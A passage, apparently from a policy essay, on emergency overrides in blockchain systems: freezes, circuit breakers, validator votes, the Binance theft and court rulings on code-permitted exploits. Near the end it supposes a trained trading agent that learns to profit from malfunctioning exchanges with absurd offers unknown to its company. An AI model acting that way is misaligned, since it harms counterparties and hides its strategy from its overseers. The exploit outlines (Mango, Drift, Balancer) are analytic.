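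The standing cost is the hardest part to estimate. The study calculates it as the project's market value × a discount rate × (1 − s), where s is the community's average sentiment on a scale from −1 to +1. The sentiment scores come from a program that rated the emotional tone of words in 271 forum and Twitter posts. The study reports the average, +0.028, as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions.

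That number is the average of ten group averages, so three posts about Gnosis count for as much as 50 posts from a general Twitter discussion. Weighting every post equally gives about +0.007. Either figure is so close to zero that it changes the standing cost by less than 3%. Tone is also a poor measure of approval, since a furious post about a thief might support freezing the thief's money and a polite one might oppose it. The standing cost therefore depends almost entirely on the discount rate, and the study advises treating it as a tool for thinking, not something designers can observe.

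Keeping an emergency power creates a continuing risk that thieves will steal it. Travers Smith describe how attackers robbed Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, after posing as a trading firm. They met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own money to seem genuine. Eventually they obtained approvals that Drift's Security Council had signed in advance. On 1 April 2026 they used these to list a worthless token as collateral, remove the withdrawal limits and take about $285 million in twelve minutes.

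Drift's council could change the system with no waiting period. A one-day delay might have let somebody notice that the withdrawal limits were about to be removed, but it would also have made the council useless in an emergency. A partial solution is to let a council pause the system immediately but make it wait before changing anything else. An attacker who stole only the power to pause could cause serious disruption but could not list a fake token.

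### Can software do the overriding?

A program can react faster than any keyholder, so designers have tried to encode the override too. The simplest version is an automatic pause, or circuit breaker. *Ethereum Community Proposes 'Circuit Breaker' to Protect Protocols From Major Outflows* (Young, 2023) reports on a proposed standard that would halt withdrawals from a protocol once they passed a preset threshold.

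Phylax Systems' *ERC4626CumulativeOutflowAssertion* documents a rule of this kind for vaults, which are contracts that pool deposits. The rule limits net outflows over a rolling period to a set share of what the vault holds. With $100 million in the vault and a limit of 10% a day, a thief could take at most $10 million on the first day. The rule provides the ceiling on losses that the cost formula lacks, and it works without anyone having to respond.

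The rule applies equally to thefts and panics, though. If honest depositors want to withdraw $15 million on a day when prices are crashing, only the first $10 million can leave. Raising the limit to 20% would let them withdraw all of it, but would also double what a thief could take. An automatic pause mostly gives people time to decide what to do, and someone still has to find and fix the flaw before the next period begins, or the thief can take more.

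These rules work best when a program can count what triggers them. Many of Ethereum's validators normally get their blocks from specialist companies called builders, but their software has a circuit breaker that switches back to assembling blocks locally if too many go missing. In December 2025 a bug took down nearly every computer running Prysm, one of the programs that validators use. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, found that validators missed more than 30% of their turns at the worst point, but that Ethereum never stopped finalising blocks. Flashbots reports that the episode included a fallback to local block production. Missed turns are easy to recognise, and in this case nobody was trying to trigger the breaker for profit.

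Phylax's main product, the Credible Layer, tries to stop an exploit before it reaches the ledger. *Credible Blocks*, a description of the design on the Flashbots forum, sets out the steps:

1. A protocol's developers write an assertion, a condition that must stay true. Euler's version requires that no healthy account can become open to forced sale within a single transaction.
2. The builder runs each transaction that touches the protocol and checks whether the assertion still holds afterwards.
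3. If it does not, the builder removes the transaction and re-runs the ones that came after it.

*Credible Blocks* reports that the checks added about 50 milliseconds to building a block in an early test with 1,900 transactions, 599 of them malicious. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, has enabled the system for any application that opts in, and Euler was among the first users. Because the checks run before a transaction takes effect, they could stop single-transaction attacks, which leave human responders no time to act.

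An assertion is like a specification in formal verification, except that a builder tests it on every transaction, so nobody has to prove it in advance. A good assertion would have blocked The DAO's attacker even with the bug still in the code, but assertions can omit cases, just as specifications can. The study credits Phylax with "zero false positives by construction", which is true only in the sense that the builder removes nothing except what the assertion forbids. An assertion drafted too broadly will block honest users' transactions.

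One objection is that a builder who drops valid transactions is a censor. Blockchains are supposed to accept any transaction that follows the rules and pays the fee, and a tool that removes thefts could also remove payments to a political group. *Credible Blocks* replies that each application writes its own assertions, which apply only to transactions that touch that application, so Phylax adds no central list of forbidden behaviour.

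The reply is convincing about the assertions themselves, since smart contracts already reject instructions that break their conditions, but less convincing about whoever enforces them. A payment that a contract rejects normally leaves a record on Ethereum, but one that a builder drops beforehand leaves the user no evidence on the ledger. Under the design, anyone could prove that a builder had allowed a forbidden transaction, and the builder would lose a bond, but there is no matching penalty described for dropping a permitted one. On Linea, users would have to trust the operator who orders the transactions, and Linea was one of the sixteen networks in the scan that had a freeze function.

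Code can also limit the people who hold an override. The staking service Lido gave a committee a pause contract, GateSeal, that works only once. Four Pillars compares it to a fuse that must be replaced after it blows. In April 2026 a proposal to Lido's members would have replaced it with a permanent mechanism. Other projects have set an expiry date for the override, which is risky because an attack may come later. When Balancer was attacked in November 2025, some of its older pools could not be paused because the period for pausing them had ended. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers should expire only once a protocol has passed agreed security tests, and that councils should have to be renewed regularly.

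Renewal can become a formality. The study's example is Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for the Cardano blockchain, takes up the idea of bounded, time-limited overrides but still lists when to hand power to an emergency committee and how to take it back as open questions.

In automatic screening, a bad assertion blocks honest users permanently unless somebody can change it. Anyone who can change it holds an override, so thieves like those who robbed Drift have a reason to befriend them.

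Nobody can change or pause the contracts that run Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum network, warned that part of the service's cryptography was no longer safe. The contracts held about $491 million at the time. The foundation could not fix them, so it told users to withdraw their money over the coming weeks and asked them not to panic.

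## Four emergencies and the people who decided them

Nobody could pause Tornado Cash, so the Ethereum Foundation could only advise its users to leave. In four other emergencies, between March 2025 and October 2026, people had an override. To use it, they had to decide who would bear losses of millions or billions of dollars, and some of them had their own money at stake.

### Hyperliquid's validators choose a price

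Hyperliquid is a trading platform with its own blockchain. Its main product is the perpetual future, a contract that pays according to an asset's price without anyone delivering the asset. Every dollar one trader gains comes from a trader on the other side. Traders post collateral, and when losses have used up most of it, the platform closes the position. If nobody in the market will take over the position, a vault funded by users does, and those users share its profits and losses.

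On 26 March 2025, a trader opened a short position (one that gains if the price falls) worth several million dollars in JELLY, a thinly traded joke token. The trader then withdrew collateral until the platform closed the position and passed it to the vault. Meanwhile, buyers pushed the token to several times its earlier price, and the vault's paper loss passed $10 million. The code allowed all of this, and nothing stopped the vault from taking on a position of several million dollars in a token so small that a few million could move its price.

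The same day, Hyperliquid's validators voted to remove JELLY from the platform. They settled every open contract at $0.0095, roughly where the trader had opened the short and far below the market price. Hyperliquid announced that the vault had ended the day about $700,000 in profit.

Suppose another trader had bought contracts on a million JELLY at $0.02 and the price had reached $0.04. That trader would have been $20,000 ahead at the market price, but settlement at $0.0095 turned the gain into a loss of $10,500. The $30,500 difference went to the other side of the market, where the vault now held a very large position.

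The validators had a reasonable argument for using an old price. Somebody had manipulated the current one, and honouring it would have rewarded the manipulator with the vault depositors' money. But the validators chose the price after they could see what each price would cost the vault. Their own stakes were in Hyperliquid's token, which would probably have lost value if the vault had collapsed.

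The Hyper Foundation, which supports the platform, promised to fully compensate traders, except for addresses it had flagged. This undid most of the harm to people who had innocently bet on a rise, but also left the foundation to decide who was innocent. Gracy Chen, chief executive of the rival exchange Bitget, compared Hyperliquid's conduct to that of FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. She had a commercial reason to criticize Hyperliquid, but many people without one also complained.

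Hyperliquid then said it would limit how much of the vault could back liquidated positions, cap positions based on the size of the token's market, and have validators use the blockchain to vote on removals. The first two changes would have made this attack much harder. The third makes votes visible but doesn't change the voters' interests.

### Sui's validators freeze first and vote later

Two months later, validators on another blockchain, Sui, froze the money first and then voted on where it should go. Hyperliquid's validators had made both decisions together.

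On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The exchange's code had a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to handle, which let the attacker deposit a trivial amount and receive credit for an enormous one. The attacker moved roughly $58 million to Ethereum. The other $162 million stayed on Sui because validators refused to process transactions from the attacker's addresses.

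Elem and Talmon record that Sui's validators kept their blocklist in a configuration file, whereas BNB Chain wrote one into its software after a $570 million exploit in 2022. A Sui transaction needs the approval of validators holding more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators holding a third can block one. If enough operators add the same address to their lists, they can do this without a vote or new code.

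Refusing transactions kept the money in place but could not return it, because only the attacker had the keys. Returning it required new software that would accept a transfer from the attacker's addresses without the attacker's signature. The validators put this to a stake-weighted vote, and 90.9% of the stake was in favour. The Sui Foundation, which had lent Cetus money to help repay its customers, abstained.

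That majority is weak evidence of what people thought of the freeze. The money was already frozen when they voted, so the practical choice was between returning it to Cetus's customers and leaving it unusable. Critics objected to validators being able to block an address at all, and nobody voted on that question. Justin Bons, founder of the investment firm Cyber Capital, accused the validators of colluding to censor transactions.

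Still, the vote came with a public proposal that set out what money would move and where, and anyone with a competing claim had a few days to come forward. Hyperliquid's traders never had that notice or opportunity. The freeze made the wait possible because the attacker could not use the time to escape.

### One bug at Balancer, several responses

Balancer is an exchange that runs the same smart contracts on several blockchains. On 3 November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from its pools of tokens. Rounding away a fraction of a unit is harmless when a pool holds millions of them, so the attacker first traded a pool's recorded balances down to a handful of the smallest possible units, where recording 17.9 as 17 is a 5% error. The attacker then repeated the mispriced trade many times in a single transaction.

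Because the pools and tokens were in so many places, different people had the power to respond in each.

**Balancer** had let its power to pause the older pools expire, which left the pools with the longest safe record unprotected against a flaw that had been there all along. The newer pools were still within their pause period, and Elem and Talmon record that an automatic pause shut them. Dropping the safeguard seems reasonable once a contract has run for a long time without trouble, and a pool that nobody can pause is more attractive to users who distrust administrators.

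**StakeWise** issues a token that represents ether its users have staked. A group of its keyholders could destroy tokens at one address and create the same number at another, and they used this power to recover $20.7 million. They needed no help from Ethereum's validators, since a token is only an entry in a smart contract's list. But they could have done the same to any other holder, and StakeWise later moved to give up the power. Its users no longer have to trust the keyholders as much, but the keyholders will not be able to rescue the next victim of a theft this way.

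**Sonic and Berachain**, two of the networks where Balancer ran, intervened at the network level. Sonic used a function that freezes individual accounts, which stopped only part of the loss. Berachain halted its whole blockchain, which kept the thief from moving anything there but also blocked everyone else, including people who had never used Balancer.

**Gnosis Chain** acted in two steps, as Sui had. In November, the board that controls its bridge, the link for moving assets to other blockchains, imposed a freeze. In December, the network adopted a fork to recover $9.4 million. The operators of the network's computers had weeks to consider the fork and could refuse it, as the minority who kept Ethereum Classic running did after The DAO.

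StakeWise and Gnosis Chain together recovered about $30 million. Which victims benefited had little to do with how careful they had been. Two people could have put the same amount into pools with the same flaw on the same day. If the thief took one person's share in StakeWise's token and the other's in plain ether, keyholders could restore the first but not the second. Anyone who relies on overrides for protection depends on the people who control that asset on that network.

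### Binance and the coins with an issuer

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, keeps its customers' coins in wallets it controls, and the customers have a claim against the company. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from those wallets, across ten blockchains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denied involvement.

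No smart contract malfunctioned. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued within hours of the theft, reported unauthorised withdrawals but no sign that anyone had stolen a private key. The attackers had apparently reached the system that asks for signatures. A lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) compared this to hijacking "the system that tells the vault to release money". According to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026), Binance later reported that the attackers had used a compromised employee computer and the company's internal AI tool to reach two wallet engineers nine days before the theft. Binance had not established that an AI model planned or carried out the theft by itself.

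The signatures on the withdrawals were valid, so the validators on all those blockchains correctly processed them. Better auditing of smart contracts would not have helped, because the encoded rule (move the coins if the right key signs) worked as intended. Only people who knew that Binance had not meant to sign could tell these transfers from ordinary ones.

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) relays TRM Labs' timetable of the freezes. Combined with Chowdhary's account of who raised the alarm, it gives this sequence:

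| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Main theft begins; most of the money is gone in about 20 minutes |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million of its dollar tokens, USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million of its own, USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance says publicly that it is investigating a potential problem |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar tokens |
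| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's venture, freezes 27.8 million |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council moves about $30 million out of the attacker's wallet |

The first two freezes stopped about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main sweep of the wallets. Both issuers froze more later, and Binance put the total at about $3 billion in a statement the next day. By 3 November it had revised this to $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted, 45% of $6.34 billion.

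No override prevented the theft, which was mostly over before Monahan contacted Tether. The freezes worked because an issuer keeps control of its tokens after a thief takes them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, and TRM Labs estimated that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in these two coins. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not $296 million of XRP, a separate coin associated with the company. The 2025 theft from Bybit was almost entirely ether, and weeks later only about 3% of the money had been frozen. Novaknown concludes that the response to the Binance theft did better mainly because so much of the money was in tokens with an issuer.

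Arbitrum's council acted about four hours after the theft began. In April it had taken about two days to decide on the same step for the ether stolen from Kelp DAO. Once a council has used a power, using it again takes less argument. This speeds up rescues, but it also makes it more important to settle the conditions that Arbitrum's users had asked the council to publish.

### What it cost to escape a freeze

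The attackers knew which tokens an issuer could freeze and sold them at a loss to avoid a freeze. According to *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack*, by crypto research regulation lab (2026), they exchanged $325 million of USDT for about $285 million of ether, a discount of more than 12%. A stolen dollar token is worth a dollar if nobody freezes it and nothing if somebody does, so selling it for 88 cents is worthwhile if the chance of a freeze is above 12%. That evening, the chance was much higher. The power to freeze therefore cost even thieves who sold quickly about an eighth of the tokens' value.

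The blockchain data firm Bitquery estimated that the attackers lost about $119 million to bad prices (*Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is about 2% of what they took. According to Novaknown, about $60 million went to fast traders and their bots, almost $30 million to the people who assemble and validate blocks, and most of the rest to people who supplied exchanges with coins. None of this money went back to Binance, and a network's validators could profit from a theft that other people were trying to stop.

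The attackers also found a way out through Aave, a lending protocol, where they deposited 60 million USDT and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it. An issuer freezes whole addresses, and a lending pool's address holds all of its customers' deposits, so freezing the attackers' share would have frozen everyone else's too. Aave instead restricted new borrowing and deposits across its markets.

Binance also used its own override, halting deposits and withdrawals. This limited further losses but prevented customers from moving funds in or out. Some traders had borrowed to make larger bets. When prices fell, they could not deposit more collateral, so Binance's systems closed their positions at a loss. A promise to replace stolen coins does not obviously cover those trading losses.

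Customers whose coins were stolen did better. The Straits Times' *Binance details US$3.6 billion in net outflows after cyber theft* (2026) reports that Binance had used corporate, emergency and insurance funds to replace about 95% of the stolen assets and would bear the loss itself. Its emergency fund held $1 billion, less than a sixth of the amount stolen. Most of the compensation therefore depended on the company's other money and its willingness to pay, as it does when a bond is smaller than the harm. Binance had the money and was willing to pay, and its business would hardly have survived if it had refused.

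### Frozen until when, and by whose decision?

Freezing the tokens did not return them to the victim. An issuer can cancel frozen tokens and issue new ones to the victim, but it first has to be sure who the victim is. Binance said that some companies wanted a court order before releasing what they had frozen. In November, a court in Abu Dhabi, where Binance has its global hub, ordered Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other companies to keep the stolen tokens frozen and not lend or exchange them. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) adds that the court did not accuse these companies of wrongdoing. The order does not cover Tether, which said it would work directly with Binance on reissuing its tokens.

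Binance also tried to recover the bitcoin. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes court notices sent as Bitcoin transactions, in English, Korean and Chinese, to wallets holding about 21,543 bitcoin. The notices cannot lock the wallets, but they may make the coins harder to spend, because an exchange that accepts the coins can no longer easily deny knowing about the claim.

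The court acted roughly three weeks after the issuers froze the tokens. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that until recently Circle froze tokens only after receiving a court order, which could come too late to matter. This time Circle and Tether both acted at the request of Binance and the US government. Weeks and Kharif also report complaints that Tether has been inconsistent, letting some tokens go and holding others indefinitely, and that it sometimes charges a fee to return them.

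The economist Michel Santi (2026), in *Crypto*, supports freezing stolen money but objects to issuers doing it without a judge or a deadline. He points out that they also profit from it. An issuer invests the dollars behind its tokens, mostly in US government debt, and keeps the interest. At about 4% a year, $3 billion of frozen tokens earns roughly $330,000 a day (3 billion × 0.04 / 365). The issuer would earn the same on unfrozen tokens, but freezing a token prevents its holder from ending that income by redeeming it.

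Santi cites the security firm BlockSec's finding that Tether later unfroze only 3.6% of the addresses it had frozen in 2025. The rate could be low because almost all the freezes were correct, or because wrongly frozen holders had no effective way to appeal. An independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the cases to distinguish these explanations, much as experts could review Kleros's old verdicts.

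Two lawsuits in New York challenge freezes that may have been mistaken. Conduit, a payments company, claims that Tether has frozen $2.76 million of its money since September 2025 and referred it to Brazilian police, who had never targeted its address. Two Thai businessmen are challenging a freeze of $42.4 million that had lasted more than three months. They say they were never Tether's customers and Tether acted before any court had issued a warrant. Tether disputes the claims, and no judge had ruled by early November. The plaintiffs in both cases want the interest earned during the freeze. At 4% a year, three months' interest on $42.4 million would be about $424,000.

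Issuers can also be in a dispute with the person whose tokens they freeze. Elem and Talmon list a case in which World Liberty Financial blocked $107 million of its own token held by Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had invested in the venture.

One compromise is to let issuers freeze funds at once but make the freeze expire after, say, 30 days unless a court extends it. The Abu Dhabi order would have met that deadline, as would orders in most large thefts, where the victim can afford lawyers. Someone who had lost $5,000 probably could not get an order in time, and the thief would regain the money. A quicker process for small claims would need somebody to hear them, and issuers could pay for that out of the interest.

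### Would slower payments have helped?

After the theft, some developers decided to add delays. Unit, a service that moves assets between blockchains and trading venues, announced delays on deposits and withdrawals the next day, to give information about stolen assets more time to arrive. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto’s Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) reports that members of Aave's community also asked for flow limits, like Phylax's cap on vault withdrawals. Tian Zeng, who runs the hedge fund Third Eye, wanted settlement to take perhaps an hour, rather than the full day conventional markets allow.

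A one-hour delay would have been just enough on the night of the theft, since Tether's first large freeze came 56 minutes after the main theft began. But a delay only helps if somebody can cancel the payment before the delay ends. If bitcoin transfers took an hour to settle and nobody had the authority to stop one, the thief would receive the coins an hour later. Adding a delay to such a system therefore also means adding an override and deciding who should hold it.

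Delays at one service do not stop the thief from using another. They also hold up honest customers, including traders who need to add collateral quickly when prices are falling, which was the problem Binance's own halt created.

A flow limit of $500 million an hour on Binance's wallets would have kept the attackers from taking more than that before the first freezes. Customers would also have needed at least seven hours to withdraw the $3.6 billion net they took out once Binance reopened. A company might accept that delay if attackers cannot also reach the system that sets the limit.

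Tarun Chitra, chief executive of the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, told Claims Journal that advances in AI are making attacks harder to contain, which increases the pressure for such controls. He also doubted that conventional finance is safer, since its code is old and its staff do not respond around the clock. Others in the industry said that large institutions want to be able to stop or reverse a transfer. Both views can be right, because a bank may be easier to break into than a well-tested smart contract and still lose less if it has more chances to intervene before the money becomes unrecoverable.

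### Interests, notice and appeal

| Emergency | Who decided | Their own interest | Notice to those affected | Way to challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid | Validators; a foundation decided whom to exclude from refunds | The platform's vault faced a loss of over $10 million | None before settlement | No separate body |
| Sui | Validators | Confidence in their network | None before the freeze; a few days before the transfer | A vote, after the freeze |
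| Balancer: StakeWise | Keyholders | Confidence in their token | None before they destroyed the tokens | No separate body |
| Balancer: Gnosis Chain | The bridge's board, then the network's operators | Confidence in their network | Weeks before the fork | Operators could refuse the new software |
| Binance | Token issuers, at the request of Binance and the US government | Interest on the frozen reserves | None before the freezes | The issuer, then a court |

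Everyone who could act had some interest in the result, because the power to override comes from running the system or owning part of it. Some interests bore more directly on the decision than others. Sui's validators and StakeWise's keyholders returned money to other people and gained mainly in reputation, while Hyperliquid's validators chose a settlement price that moved money into their own platform's vault. Other systems could easily follow the Sui Foundation's precedent of abstaining, but it would be even better to give decisions about settlement prices to somebody with no position in the market.

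If a project announced a freeze in advance, the thief would move the money, but the project can still announce the conditions under which it will freeze anything. Elem and Talmon borrow four such conditions from constitutional law on emergencies: officials should act only as a last resort, use only powers they have been expressly given, do no more than the threat requires, and aim only at ending the emergency. StakeWise did well on the third condition because it touched only the thief's tokens, while Berachain's halt affected every user of the network. Arbitrum's council did poorly on the second because it relied on a general power in April.

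Who should be allowed to act also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An issuer can lift a mistaken freeze within minutes of discovering the mistake. It is much harder to recover tokens that someone has destroyed, reissued and sold, or to reopen contracts settled at the wrong price. The case for letting a council pause at once but wait before changing anything therefore applies to freezes too. Someone disinterested should be involved before the money moves to a new owner. Sui and Gnosis Chain partly followed this pattern. But even a temporary freeze can do lasting damage. If Conduit wins its case, it will get its $2.76 million back, perhaps with interest, but it will still have gone more than a year without the money.

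## What courts do when the code allowed the act

Conduit's claim against Tether raises the familiar legal question of who owns the money. Courts have had more trouble with people who took money by sending a program instructions that it accepted. These defendants argue that they broke no rules because the program's rules were the only ones. American judges have acquitted the defendants in two such prosecutions, but on narrower grounds than the slogan "code is law" suggests.

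### Borrowing without a promise to repay

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Its customers could borrow against everything in their accounts, including paper profits on trades they had not closed. In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used this feature in three steps:

1. He opened two accounts and had one sell the other a huge number of perpetual futures on MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token. Whatever one account gained, the other would lose.
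2. He bought MNGO on other exchanges, where Mango's oracle got its prices. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour.
3. He borrowed about $110 million in other coins against the winning account's paper profit and withdrew them.

In round numbers, 400 million contracts bought at 4 cents each gain $200 million once the price reaches 54 cents. The losing account owes the same amount, but its owner can abandon the account. When the price of MNGO fell back, the collateral for the loans was nearly worthless.

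Eisenberg publicly described his trades on Mango as a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he would return about $67 million and keep the rest, and they would not file a criminal complaint. The vote did not bind prosecutors, who charged him. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of Eisenberg's three convictions and acquitted him of the third. Prosecutors could decide whether to bring the two vacated charges, both commodities charges, again. The judge vacated them because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and he found too little to connect those charges with New York, where the trial took place.

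Only the acquittal for wire fraud depended on how Mango worked. Wire fraud requires a false statement or promise, and the judge found neither. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he noted that Mango had no terms of service and that no evidence showed it required borrowers to promise repayment. He wrote that there was "just the word 'borrow,'" and that the button could as easily have had a different label. Prosecutors also argued that Eisenberg had falsely implied his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself.

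The ruling did not make everything that Mango's code allowed lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market and did not consider Mango's functions relevant to them. Someone who bought MNGO on another exchange that day, at ten times the morning's price, had not agreed to Mango's rules.

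Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. This seems to be their best argument. The DAO's terms ranked its code above any explanation on its website, but Mango had no such terms, so its guide is good evidence of what users understood the "borrow" button to mean. Prosecutors also compared Mango's code with the software banks use to approve loans, and noted that people could change or pause Mango's code, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported.

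### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers with degrees from MIT, took about $25 million from automated trading bots in April 2023. The bots made money by "sandwiching" other people's orders, buying just before a large order pushed the price up and selling just after it. Chowdhary (2026) recounts in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* how the brothers placed eight transactions as bait and the bots arranged trades around them.

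Those trades went into a proposed block, which a relay was supposed to keep sealed until a validator committed to it by signing a summary. The brothers ran the validator, which signed a summary containing false data. The relay did not check the data and opened the block. The brothers could then replace some of the transactions with their own, leaving the bots with tokens they had bought but could not sell at a profit.

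Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that jurors in the case deliberated for three days after a three-week trial without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026.

Her reasoning was similar to Subramanian's, and Protos reports that she drew the comparison herself. A lie is fraud only if it is material, meaning roughly that it could influence its recipient. The false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read it. She accepted that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of the software but described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*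 quotes her as adding that she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

This acquittal is more secure than Eisenberg's. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. A jury had already convicted Eisenberg, so an appeal court could restore its verdict without trying him again.

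Together, the rulings mean that the less a program checks, the harder it is to defraud, since data that nobody reads cannot deceive anyone. The same is true of a form that a clerk stamps without reading, but a clerk usually works for an organisation with written rules about who may apply. A protocol's developers could close much of this gap with a page of written terms in ordinary English. If Mango had required users to promise repayment, borrowing with no intention of repaying would have been much easier to prosecute.

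Ethereum automatically penalised the brothers' validator about one ether, then worth roughly $1,800. Theirs was apparently the only deliberate offence in Edgington's account of slashing. Even losing the whole deposit of 32 ether would have cost them less than $60,000, compared with a gain of $25 million.

Designers of a bond scheme have to decide whether a penalty punishes a forbidden act or charges for a permitted one. The legal economist Robert Cooter draws this distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A parking fee and a parking fine can both be $50, but only the driver who pays the fine has broken a rule. Slashing deducts ether from a deposit in either case, so no one can tell from the code alone which one its designers meant. An operator who forfeits a $5,000 bond might argue that the money was the price of the act. Whoever writes the bond contract can prevent that argument by stating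 in words that forfeiting the bond does not make the breach acceptable or settle the victim's claim.

There was also a good reason not to turn the protocol's expectations into criminal law. A validator that tries an unusual strategy should be able to find out beforehand whether it is a crime. Prosecutors had relied on the idea of an "honest validator", and Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, worried that this would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

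Other defendants have been convicted. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over a theft from another crypto exchange. Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer who exploited two exchanges in 2022, pleaded guilty to computer fraud and received a three-year sentence. The results depend heavily on which offence prosecutors charge and what they can prove about the instructions the defendant sent.

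### Two programs trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a different problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), because no person had decided to make the disputed trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written mainly by one of its founders, Maxime Boonen.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its program that normally supplied the exchange with buy and sell offers. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped making new offers. The exchange's software then wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer able to cover their debts. It forced them to buy ether at the best price on offer, and almost the only offers left were B2C2's, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

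B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued Quoine, relying on a term in their contract that made completed trades irreversible.

Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it or, in some circumstances, if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known. But B2C2's program had no beliefs, and Boonen learned of the trades only afterwards.

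Four of the five judges considered what Boonen was thinking from the time he wrote the program until the trades. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so they did only what their programmers had set them to do. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that an offer of 10 bitcoin would only ever be accepted by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price as a fallback to protect B2C2 when the program had too little market data. The majority accepted this explanation and upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract.

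They also thought the customers' mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about the price in the contract. The customers had assumed that the exchange would never let trades like these happen, and a false assumption about how a platform will behave does not normally cancel a contract made on it.

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades when they occurred, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He thought B2C2 was not entitled to keep a windfall that an honest human could not have accepted just because it had replaced human traders with software.

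The majority's approach gives traders certainty, which matters when programs make thousands of trades an hour and each trade may depend on the one before. It also works reasonably well when a person chose the price. The bidders who won MakerDAO's ether with zero bids would have had more trouble with this test than Boonen did, because anyone who programs a bid of zero presumably expects it to win only when something has gone wrong.

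The test is hard to apply to a learned system because nobody may have chosen the price. Suppose a company trains a trading agent to make profits, and the agent learns to make absurd offers because they are occasionally accepted when an exchange breaks down. No programmer wrote "10 bitcoin", and nobody at the company knows about this strategy. If the court looks only for a guilty programmer, the trade stands, and the company benefits from not having investigated what its agent learned.

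A court could instead ask what the company should have known when it deployed the agent. If the agent had exploited broken exchanges in testing, the company would struggle to claim ignorance. But using test results this way makes careful testing legally risky, unless courts also treat careless companies as if they knew what a proper test would have revealed.

The agent's output is another possible source of evidence. Many AI agents write out reasoning before they act, and a log might include a line such as "the exchange appears to be malfunctioning, so sell now". The law normally treats what a human agent knows as known to the person who employed them, but it is unclear whether a court would treat this text as knowledge. The text may also be a poor guide to what caused the trade.

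Mance's question avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on the state of mind of anyone involved in making the software. It works less well when the price is less extreme. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times the market level as an error, but prices 30% away from normal do occur in a crash, and traders would not know which of those trades a judge might later cancel.

### Suing an organisation with no one in charge

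In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, an American regulator sued a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) that was unincorporated and had no formal managers. The company bZeroX had run a service for trading with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders transferred control of the service to the DAO and told users that the change would help protect the project from regulators.

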